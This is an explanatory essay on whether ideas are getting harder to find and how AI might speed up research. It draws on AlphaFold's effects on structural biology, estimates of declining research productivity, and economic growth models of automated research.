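Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. The organisers had long considered a score of 90 equivalent to experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for anyone to use, and a year later the collection had grown to more than 200 million.

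Hill and Stein examined about 62,000 protein structures that experimenters deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024. They found no decline in experiments after AlphaFold's release, though a decline would be expected if its predictions could replace experiments. More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so experimenters were not simply finishing old projects. On the whole, they also did not move to proteins that AlphaFold predicts less confidently, although Hill and Stein cite another study that does find such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

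Leading journals have continued to publish experimental structures at the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still value them, and that structural biologists don't produce them only because they like the work they trained for. The predictions also have weaknesses. In one comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may want to know its shape when a drug is attached.

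Experimenters have used the predictions to make their own work easier. In the most common technique, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. The last step is much faster if they can start from a similar structure, such as that of a related protein. Researchers used to take this shortcut about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a relative of known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap had fallen below 10 points, and more than half of the structures solved with the shortcut for proteins without such a relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

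The total number of structures did not rise, which is puzzling if the work became easier. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a summary of another evaluation, reports that AlphaFold 2 users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more structures. Perhaps AlphaFold 2 helped its users while other laboratories deposited fewer structures. Or perhaps its users would have submitted more anyway, since the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, according to research cited by Hill and Stein.

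AlphaFold may have mattered more to biologists who use protein structures than to those who produce them. To test this, Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Only about 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added little for those proteins but gave new information about the rest. After the release, the number of papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the solved ones, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Hill and Stein excluded papers reporting structures, so the papers they counted were about matters such as what a protein does or how it contributes to disease.

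This increase is relative, so some of it could be research that would otherwise have gone to the solved proteins. Surprisingly, only about 2 per cent of protein papers cited AlphaFold by 2024, although Hill and Stein think many authors may use it without citing it. Papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, which supports the idea that AlphaFold caused at least part of the shift. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) respond to a worry that AI narrows research to well-established areas. They too conclude from the 2021 release that AI can redirect researchers' attention.

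Early drug research showed no similar change. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate molecules act on a given protein, and found no significant increase for proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them, so biologists had probably not already solved every protein worth targeting. Hill and Stein think it more likely that a structure is not enough to start with. A company also needs to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. If they are right, more drug research may follow once biologists have done those experiments.

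### Who decides which matrix to invert

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses an example from mathematics to explain why people still limit research output even with such tools. Statisticians often need to solve many equations at once, which they can do by inverting a matrix, or grid of numbers. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take a person weeks, while a computer can do it almost instantly. But people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

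Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on calculation and 60 on choosing the question, designing the test and deciding what the result means. A computer that makes the calculation instant cuts the project to 60 hours, so the same researcher can finish two thirds more projects. An even faster computer saves no more time. In practice, researchers would also change what they do, for example by running a thousand calculations where they used to run one. They would learn more, but they would also have more results to judge.

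AlphaFold played a similar part in a discovery about fertilisation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her laboratory had found that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilised, but they didn't know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, that nobody had linked to reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer. They tested this with further experiments and published the result in 2024.

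AlphaFold did more here than speed up a calculation, because Pauli's team got its hypothesis from AlphaFold's prediction. But the team had chosen the problem years earlier, and it designed the experiments and decided that the evidence was good enough. The same was true of the corn breeders and the engineers on BITNET, whose tools did particular steps that somebody had specified in advance. The limits of the tools built so far don't show that people must always choose the matrix. General-purpose AI systems might be able to do it, and we can't tell from the history of earlier tools whether they will.

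### A hundred million times more computing, and growth of 2 per cent

According to Jones, an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is roughly 27 doublings, or growth of about 40 per cent a year for half a century. If research effort as a whole had grown that fast, the equation (with λ = 1 and β = 3) would imply that ideas are now growing by more than 10 per cent a year, but American income per person has kept growing by about 2 per cent a year. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks in Conversable Economist (2026) whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted so little change in growth.

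One reading of this is that tools helped a great deal, but ideas were getting harder to find. Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing down. AI could then be the latest of these tools, and keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

The second reading is that computers mattered less than their speed suggests, because they did only a small part of the work. Jones notes that computers are everywhere, yet they earn only a few per cent of the economy's income because their prices have fallen so fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes past automation as replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, but this helps only with the tasks that machines can do. The small income share is not conclusive, because it covers the whole economy rather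 than research, and because a cheap tool can be very useful. For example, a book of logarithms cost little compared with the value of the astronomer's time it saved.

We cannot tell from growth figures alone which of the two readings is right. In the estimates by Fernald and Jones, research effort grew by 4.2 per cent a year and ideas by 1.6 per cent. If λ is 1 and tools added nothing beyond this, β is about 2.6. But if better tools also made each researcher 2 per cent more productive every year, and the estimates missed this, effort actually grew by 6.2 per cent a year, and β must be about 3.9 to give the same growth in ideas. Without those tools, growth in ideas would then eventually have fallen to about 1.1 per cent.

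An extra 2 per cent a year would require only one tool every decade that made researchers about a fifth more productive. The studies of BITNET and AlphaFold make effects of roughly that size plausible, at least within a field, but do not establish them. Collaboration between universities and the share of papers on unsolved proteins are both indirect measures of how much researchers discover.

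## Why does the same progress need ever more research effort?

American research has gained many more people and much better tools since the 1930s, yet the economy does not grow any faster. Each unit of research effort must therefore yield less growth than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure this decline. It covers the whole US economy and, separately, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. Their 2017 working paper gives the full calculations.

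They measure research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the research effort behind it. If β were 0, as Romer originally assumed, this ratio would stay constant.

### Turning spending into researchers

Firms and governments usually record how much they spend on research rather than the amount of research effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide R&D spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the dispute for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million fifty years later when a scientist earns $80,000. In both years it has 1,000 effective researchers,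 even if it spends half the money on equipment and employs only 500 scientists.

Dividing by wages rather than prices matters because Romer's theory, which is being tested, is about numbers of people. As an economy gets richer, the same number of people can buy more goods. Effort measured in goods would therefore rise, and research productivity would appear to fall, even if the theory were true.

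The method also adjusts for ability, since a less able researcher who earns less adds less to the total. But it does not adjust for better equipment. Spending equal to one salary counts as one researcher, whether it buys a 1970 computer or a far faster modern one. Any help from better tools therefore shows up as higher research productivity, and the declines Bloom and colleagues report happened despite that help.

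"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth across the whole economy with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, halving every 13 years on average. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because growth itself slowed by less than half.

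### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind it by adding up R&D spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they estimated the relevant share of spending from the share of patents in semiconductors. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 per cent a year. Other ways of counting the spending give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

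These figures are enough to work out β.

1. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million.
2. The effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. In the idea production function with λ = 1, it rises with the stock of ideas to the power β, so 3 million to the power β must equal 18. That makes β about 0.2, which is also what we get by dividing 7 per cent by 35 per cent.
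3. Each doubling therefore raises the effort needed for the next one by about 15 per cent.

The extra 15 per cent adds up over more than twenty doublings. The same equation implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold instead of 3-million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35 per cent a year to less than 9 per cent.

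The other cases in which β can be calculated look very different.

| What improved | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Sales of public companies | three decades | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 2.5 |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
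| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |

Chips have the lowest β even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. This is because β measures how much harder research gets for a given improvement, not for each year that passes, and chips improved much faster. Corn yields took about half a century to double once. Corn has a β of 7.2, so a doubling of yields raises the effort needed for further growth at the same rate about 150-fold. For the economy as a whole, a doubling raises it about tenfold. Bloom and colleagues think that firms kept pouring effort into chips because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

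Some of the difference in β depends on the choice of units. The number of transistors along one edge of a chip grows half as fast as the number on its surface, so measuring progress along the edge would double β to 0.4. A value of λ below 1 would lower every β in proportion, because the growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. Neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap in β between chips and corn.

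The crop figures in the table count only research on seeds, such as breeding and genetic modification. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection lowers β to 4.5 for corn and 3.8 for soybeans. It also makes cotton the one clear exception, with its research productivity rising by 1.3 per cent a year.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on particular diseases by counting publications. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so productivity in a field apparently doesn't always decline steadily.

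The company figures are less reliable, because a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as entering a larger market. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's sales fell, although including them made little difference. Research productivity declined in about 88 per cent of the 469 firms they could follow for three decades. Clancy reports that other researchers have found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

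### Easy finds and long apprenticeships

The simplest explanation is that researchers tend to find the easier ideas first. Once every farmer had planted hybrid corn, for example, breeders had to look elsewhere for the next gain. This explanation is hard to test directly because nobody can list the ideas that remain undiscovered. An estimate of β measures how quickly research got harder but doesn't identify the cause.

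Another explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2008) makes this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starting from Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. (Charles Jones, who wrote the growth accounts and is one of Bloom's co-authors, is a different economist.) New researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising in a narrower field, and those who specialise have to work in teams.

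The invention of the microprocessor shows why specialists need each other. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, who joined them, was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He used a public website to find the birth dates of about 56,000 of the inventors.

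- **Age.** The average age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- **Team size.** The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 fields of technology he examined.
- **Specialisation.** Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, by about 6 per cent per decade.

Cheaper communication could also explain larger teams, since joining BITNET, an early computer network, made universities more likely to collaborate. But it would not easily explain why teams are larger in fields where more knowledge has built up. Jones measured this accumulated knowledge by counting the earlier patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors whose patents had more of these predecessors worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged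 2.9 inventors, compared with 1.4 for amusement device patents.

The average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field, even those with more accumulated knowledge. This is partly because Jones included only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, although he found the same uniformity with other age ranges. His explanation is that people choose their field. If drug research required ten more years of study than toy design for the same lifetime income, few people would choose it. Instead, drug researchers study for about as long as toy designers but learn a smaller part of their subject.

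This burden exists because each person has one brain and one lifetime. Skills die with their owners, as in Romer's example of addition, so even a chemist's daughter has to learn chemistry from the beginning. If the essential knowledge in a field doubles, a newcomer who learns at the same speed must study twice as long or learn half as large a share of it. A longer education leaves less time for research. Benjamin Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that great inventors do not make up for a later start by producing more after early middle age.

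Teams partly solve this problem, because ten specialists together know more than any one person could. But somebody has to notice when one specialist knows a fact that solves another's problem, and this may never happen if they don't talk. A researcher who lived for 300 years, or who could copy a colleague's training overnight, would be less limited by how much there is to learn. The easy ideas would still be gone, so how much AI could change depends partly on whether the amount to learn or the shortage of easy ideas matters more.

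Jones's figures suggest that the burden accounts for only part of the decline. Starting 0.66 years later each decade would shorten a career by less than seven years over a century, which is small compared with a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Larger teams explain more of the decline. If every inventor on a patent put in as much time as before, the effort per patent would have risen by about 1.2 per cent a year, roughly a quarter of the yearly decline in research productivity across the economy. This could be an underestimate, since patents do not record ideas that nobody had because they required knowledge of two fields.

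### Percentages or absolute gains?

Some critics accept the figures but object to measuring progress by percentage growth. Clancy illustrates their argument with American corn, whose yields rose from roughly 100 to 150 bushels an acre between 1980 and 2008 while total agricultural research stayed about the same. Yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year throughout, which was growth of 1.5 per cent at the start but only 1 per cent at the end. Corn research therefore became less productive by the standard of Bloom and colleagues, but not if progress is measured in bushels added each year.

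The think tank Equitable Growth objects, in a *Must-Read* comment on the working paper, that exponential growth should not be the default just because exponential models are easy to write down. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The critics' benchmark corresponds to a β of exactly 1, at which constant effort gives constant absolute gains. Chip research has a β of 0.2, so a constant number of researchers would have added more transistors each year than the year before, and by this standard the research became more productive. The company estimates are close to 1, which is roughly neutral. The estimates for the whole economy and most of those for crops are well above 1. Economy-wide TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, but even allowing for that, the absolute gain per effective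 researcher fell about 14-fold.

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in absolute amounts rather than percentages, counting years of life saved and, separately, new drugs approved in the United States. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of five. Measuring progress in absolute amounts therefore reverses the conclusion for chips but not for most of the other cases. Percentages are still the right measure for judging whether incomes can keep growing by 2 per cent a year.

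Clancy also reports an objection by Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, such as cars replacing horses, so studying one technology at a time could miss most of what research achieves. However, research productivity also declines when output is measured by years of life saved, which include the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and later treatments, or by TFP, which includes the gains from replacing horses with cars. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining possibility, that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products while a constant number kept inventing new ones at the old rate. They consider this unlikely because a growing population should supply more researchers of both kinds.

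### Is the effort real, and are the researchers as good?

In the corn example, the estimate of β also depends heavily on which research is counted. Clancy's total for agricultural research was flat after 1980, which implies a β of 1 given steady absolute gains in yields. Bloom and colleagues counted only research on corn seed, which rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and got a β of 7.2. Their narrower measure is closer to the work that raises yields, but some gains probably came from research it leaves out.

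The estimate for the economy is less sensitive. If early statistics missed so much research that effort rose tenfold instead of 23-fold, β would fall from 3.4 to about 2.6. Spending could also be a misleading measure if firms now use more of it for purposes other than the progress being measured. Some chip research, for example, went into saving energy instead of fitting more transistors on a chip, so transistor counts understate what the research achieved. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may also do more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

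Some evidence from science does not depend on spending. According to Clancy, nearly 90 per cent of science Nobel Prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50 per cent. That could mean that recent discoveries are less impressive, or that more old discoveries have yet to receive a prize. The number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has since risen slightly, but the average paper may contribute less than it used to.

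Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. When a small share of workers do research, they may be the people best suited to it, and expanding the profession may bring in people who are less suited. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which this expansion lowers measured research productivity, but only temporarily. If that were the whole explanation, the decline would end once the share of workers in research stopped rising.

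Weighting researchers by pay should remove much of this effect, but only if pay reflects research ability. A mediocre scientist who would make an excellent banker may still be expensive to hire. The wage series also has a weakness, because the average ability of college graduates may have fallen as more people attended college. This would hold down their average wage and make research effort appear to rise faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their calculations using income per person instead of graduates' wages.

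### Do ideas still arrive but lead to less growth?

All of these estimates infer the number of new ideas from their effect on output, which works only if a given number of ideas always produces the same growth. Fort and colleagues, who found that patents per dollar of R&D had risen, dropped this assumption and studied separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. Additional R&D spending also seems to yield more patents than it used to. A firm that doubled its spending typically obtained about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 per cent more by the 2010s. These are correlations within firms, so they do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

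The new data also cover firms that earlier work missed. The company figures in the table come from publicly traded companies, whose share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent over the period. Among those companies alone, patents per dollar declined, but both breakthrough patents and citations by others to the companies' patents rose relative to spending.

Fort and colleagues also address the worry that firms now patent smaller inventions. They reason that if this were so, growth in a firm's patents should predict growth in its sales per worker less well than it used to. Instead, they found that the relationship was strongest in recent years.

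But sales are an imperfect test, because a patent can raise them without containing a useful idea. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025) found in *Patents to Products* that market leaders' patents bring in more revenue than the leaders' new products can explain, and are associated with less innovation by competitors. If such patents have become more common, useful ideas could have become scarcer without reducing the number of patents or weakening their link to sales. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. In that case each idea would add less to the economy, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find.

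Research money going to the wrong firms, rather than a shortage of ideas, may be holding growth back. Lehr (2025), an IMF economist, estimates that growing misallocation of R&D accounts for a quarter of the slowdown in US productivity growth. He also estimates that such frictions reduced growth by 18 per cent between 1975 and 2014, so growth would have been about a fifth faster without them. That would be a valuable gain, but slower growth accounts for only a small part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Explanations based on misallocation, regulation or weak competition would also need to cover why 23 times as much research effort did not make the economy grow many times faster.

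## How do economic models put AI into research?

If the same progress needs ever more research effort, long-run growth depends on how fast that effort can rise. An economy can invest part of its output in laboratories, instruments and computers, and the extra output they bring pays for still more of them. It can't get more people this way, so Erdil and Besiroglu, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024), call labour "non-accumulable".

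In a growth model, human brains are the bottleneck when adding equipment no longer speeds up discovery. Suppose research equipment grows by 3 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 1 per cent. After 55 years, each researcher has about three times as much equipment. If each can use only a limited amount, the rate of discovery eventually depends on the number of researchers alone. Once schooling and recruitment reach their limits, that number can grow only as fast as the population.

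### Three equations for research effort

AI enters these models through R, the total research effort. In the equations below, L is the number of human researchers and m is how productive AI makes each of them. M is the amount of machine input, and a is the share of research tasks that machines do. N is AI research effort, counted in equivalent human researchers.

| What AI does | Research effort | Effect on the growth of ideas |
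|---|---|---|
| Makes each researcher more productive | R = m × L | One-off gain if m rises once, faster steady growth if m keeps rising |
| Takes over a share of research tasks | R = M^a × L^(1−a) | Faster steady growth if machine input grows faster than the population |
| Substitutes fully for researchers | R = L + N | Growth eventually depends on N instead of the population |

The equation for shared tasks assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. In the last equation, N is roughly the computing power available for research divided by the amount needed to match one researcher, so N doubles when computing power doubles. If there are a million human researchers, and N starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, total effort rises by 1 per cent in the first year and by more than 80 per cent in the tenth.

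Any of the three can also lead to explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. This happens only if new ideas increase research effort, for example by making the economy rich enough to build more computers. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 3, a 1 per cent improvement in ideas raises the effort needed to maintain growth by 3 per cent. If the same improvement increases effort by more than 3 per cent, growth keeps speeding up. If it increases effort by less, long-run growth still depends on something outside this feedback loop, such as population. The threshold is β divided by λ, so with λ = 1 it would be 0.2 per cent for computer chips, where β is about 0.2.

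### Automating research task by task

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. They divide research into many tasks, each of which needs people until someone works out how a machine can do it. Machines already help them type papers, obtain data and solve equations.

When machines take over half of the tasks, there are twice as many researchers for each remaining task. The effect on growth depends on σ. If σ is below 1, plentiful machines can't make up for scarce people, and a single round of automation gives a one-off gain (as long as ideas get harder to find). If σ is 1, a single round permanently raises the growth rate, because research now relies more on an input that grows with the economy. If σ is above 1, research does not need people at all, and ordinary investment in machines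 would be enough to cause explosive growth, even without further automation. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider a value below 1 the natural assumption.

Even with σ below 1, growth can be permanently faster if automation never stops. Suppose machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks every year. The number of researchers per remaining task then rises by about 2 per cent a year, even if the population is constant. With β at 3, this adds at least two thirds of a percentage point to the annual growth of ideas, provided there are enough machines to do the automated tasks. People would still be essential after a century, though they would be doing only about 13 per cent of the original tasks.

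Growth in effort is easiest to calculate when σ equals 1, because it is then a weighted average of growth in machine input and growth in human input. Suppose machine input doubles every year (a continuously compounded rate of 69 per cent) and human input grows by 1 per cent. If machines do half of the tasks, effort grows by half of 69 plus half of 1, or about 35 per cent a year.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Growth of research effort (% a year) | Eventual growth of ideas with λ = 1 and β = 3 (% a year) |
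|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 per cent | 8 | 2.6 |
| 50 per cent | 35 | 12 |
| 90 per cent | 62 | 21 |

Ideas would take years to reach these growth rates. If they are growing by 1 per cent a year when machines take over half of the tasks, their growth rate reaches 6 per cent after about seven years. This growth is not explosive, because the example assumes that machine input doubles every year regardless of how fast ideas grow.

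The top rows of the table give us reason to doubt the assumption about σ. If computers had done a tenth of research tasks during the half-century when computing grew 40 per cent a year, this equation would imply that they added more than 3 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. Yet economic growth did not speed up. Computers may have done little of the research, ideas may have got harder to find, or σ may be below 1, in which case each further doubling of machine input adds less than the one before.

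### How much does deep-learning research rely on computing?

When σ is 1 and research is competitive, the share of tasks that machines do equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson use this equality to estimate how much a field relies on machines after it adopts deep learning. They collected data on 151 computer-vision models, published between 2012 and 2021, that either classified images or detected objects in them.

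For each model, they estimated how much computing its developers used to train it and, from the developers' publication records, how much skill went into it. They then examined whether models with more of either input outperformed others published around the same time. Across the two tasks combined, 1 per cent more computing was associated with roughly 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress.

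These figures imply that a laboratory trying to get the most from its budget would spend about a third of it on computing. Across all the estimates, the share ranges from 29 to 44 per cent. Equipment and software generally account for less than 20 per cent of research spending in American science and engineering, and the average at universities was about 6 per cent in 2020.

Besiroglu and colleagues then calculate that if all American research came to rely on computing as much as computer vision does, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, compared with an average of 1.2 per cent between 1948 and 2021. Faster growth would pay for more computing, which would make researchers more productive and speed up growth again.

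This near-doubling depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate assumes a value equivalent to a β of 0.5, whereas Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a β of about 3. With a β of 3 in the same formula, moving from the average university's equipment share to that of computer vision still raises long-run growth by about half, but only from 0.14 to 0.22 per cent a year.

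Other sciences may also not resemble computer vision, where labelled images are plentiful. Extra computing may achieve less in fields where data are scarce. The researchers who reported how much computing they used may have been the ones who used it best, which would make computing look more useful than it was. However, the data leave out the trial runs before each model's final training run, which may make computing look less useful than it was.

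Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ, the number that matters most in these models, and found values very close to 1. Their estimates are some of the only direct evidence on σ. However, their method uses an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, and it measures how computing substitutes for researchers in building image-recognition systems. It doesn't show whether computing could substitute for a field trial or a chemist at the bench.

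### When machines do all of the research

Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where machines do every research task, so research effort depends only on the number of machines. In their model, a 1 per cent improvement in ideas makes the economy about 1 per cent larger, which allows about 1 per cent more machines. With λ = 1, growth is therefore explosive if β is below 1.

They explain the mathematics with a simplified version in which the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(1−β). Suppose β is 0.5 and ideas start out growing by 2 per cent a year. After 50 years the stock of ideas has quadrupled and is growing by 4 per cent a year. The growth rate reaches 8 per cent after another 25 years, and 16 per cent 12.5 years after that. In the equation, the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 100 years. That is physically impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

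The obvious objection is that β for the economy as a whole seems to be well above 1. Aghion and colleagues note that one possible cause, the growing burden of knowledge, may not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more than a person. But if the cause is instead that the easy ideas have already been found, AI would be a better way of fishing that "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Another of their objections is that automating part of the invention process could slow growth by weakening incentives. Suppose AI does the first stage of each invention and people have to do the second. If AI makes the first stage much faster, new inventions replace old ones sooner, and a firm has less time to profit from its share of the work, so it may pay for less human research.

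Estimates of β vary so much that the same formula can produce very different forecasts. Almeida and colleagues report a version by Jones in which the long-run growth rate of ideas is population growth divided by (β − a), where a is again the share of research tasks that machines do. Growth becomes explosive as a approaches β. In Jones's example β is 0.66, so machines would have to do about 66 per cent of the tasks for growth to become explosive. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, uses a β of 0.10, which lowers that share to 10 per cent. If β is 3, even full automation would not make growth explosive.

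Almeida and colleagues also cite Klüppel and Knott, who found no sign that ideas are getting harder to find, which would put β slightly below zero. But Klüppel and Knott also estimate λ at about −0.1, which means that extra research effort slightly reduces the rate of discovery. If that were also true of AI, adding more of it would slow discovery.

### Automating production as well as research

Even if machines do all the research, it could still depend on people to make the machines. Trammell and Korinek therefore distinguish between automating research and automating production, which includes making machines, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

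If machines can do all the work of production, they can make more machines. Suppose each machine builds a fifth of another one every year, after allowing for wear and tear. The number of machines then doubles in less than four years, even without new ideas. New ideas that improve technology let each machine build more, so growth speeds up.

Natural resources would limit this, but perhaps not by much for a long time. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 per cent. In a model where that share stays at 5 per cent, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, because machines account for the other 95 per cent and their number grows with output. Machines and buildings now account for about a third of income, so output grows only about 1.5 times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, automating production would raise output growth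 from about 1.5 to 20 per cent a year.

Automating research alone raises long-run growth much less. If people still have to make the goods, 1 per cent better ideas allow the economy to buy about 1 per cent more machines for research, well below the 3 per cent needed for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run growth rate of ideas would rise from a third of population growth to a half. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, ideas would grow by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.33 per cent. Growth would still eventually stop if the population stayed constant.

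Growth could be much faster for a while before that, as money moved into machines that do research. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 per cent of American GDP, so spending on it could rise a lot. Automated research might also find ways to automate production, in which case the long-run figure for research alone would never apply.

Automating both research and production has a larger effect than automating either alone, because extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. If σ = 1, λ = 1, β = 3 and research is fully automated, growth becomes explosive once machines do more than two thirds of production work. If machines can do all of it, Trammell and Korinek find that growth is explosive whatever the value of β, at least until natural resources become scarce.

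Trammell and Korinek also question whether estimates from human research apply to AI. A larger research budget now pays for more human researchers, whose separate brains communicate slowly. Spending on AI could instead buy larger, better-connected systems, which would raise λ. An AI laboratory could also run many copies of its best system, whereas a growing human profession may have to recruit less able people. They cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that, without this decline in ability, λ/β would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3. In that case, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth of ideas from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, a large increase but not an explosion.

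The historical record may also fit a much less hopeful model. Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so both might be very low. Adding effort would then do little to speed up research, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last, but ideas would hardly be getting harder to find. In that case, AI might raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling.

### Simulations in which AI is not enough

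Almeida and colleagues say that most models let AI improve without explaining where the improvements come from. They therefore give AI algorithms their own idea production function in one of their models. Better algorithms make researchers in other fields more productive, and new ideas from those fields make AI researchers more productive.

They set β at 3.1 for the rest of the economy, following Bloom and colleagues, and at 0.4 for AI. The AI figure is based on the semiconductor industry because nobody had an equivalent estimate for algorithms. With λ at 0.8 in both and the number of researchers growing by 1 per cent a year, AI algorithms eventually improve by 5.2 per cent a year and other ideas by 1.6 per cent.

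This growth is steady because the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A 1 per cent improvement in other ideas eventually leads to algorithms that are 2 per cent better, but those algorithms in turn add only about 0.5 per cent to other ideas. Still, if AI did not improve, other ideas would grow by only about 0.26 per cent a year, so improvements in AI make their long-run growth about six times as fast.

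The growth also depends on people. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year instead, the model's long-run growth rates become −1.6 and −5.2 per cent. Nothing in the equations destroys ideas, so growth would actually fall towards zero rather than become negative, as in Jones's "Empty Planet". But if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier (a β of −0.4 for AI), growth can be explosive even while the number of researchers falls.

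Almeida and colleagues also ran the model with official projections of US population growth for the rest of the century. Growth surges for about ten years and then slows. By the end of the century, it is 9 per cent a year for AI and 2.6 per cent for other ideas. The size of the surge is not very informative because it depends on the units they use to measure the two stocks of ideas.

They try two other ways of adding AI. In one, AI raises λ by helping researchers rule out dead ends, and growth explodes if the population is growing or collapses if it is shrinking. In the other, AI helps researchers combine existing ideas, and growth surges temporarily, then again depends on population. They conclude that AI alone may not be enough to keep speeding up the production of ideas, and that a growth explosion is not imminent.

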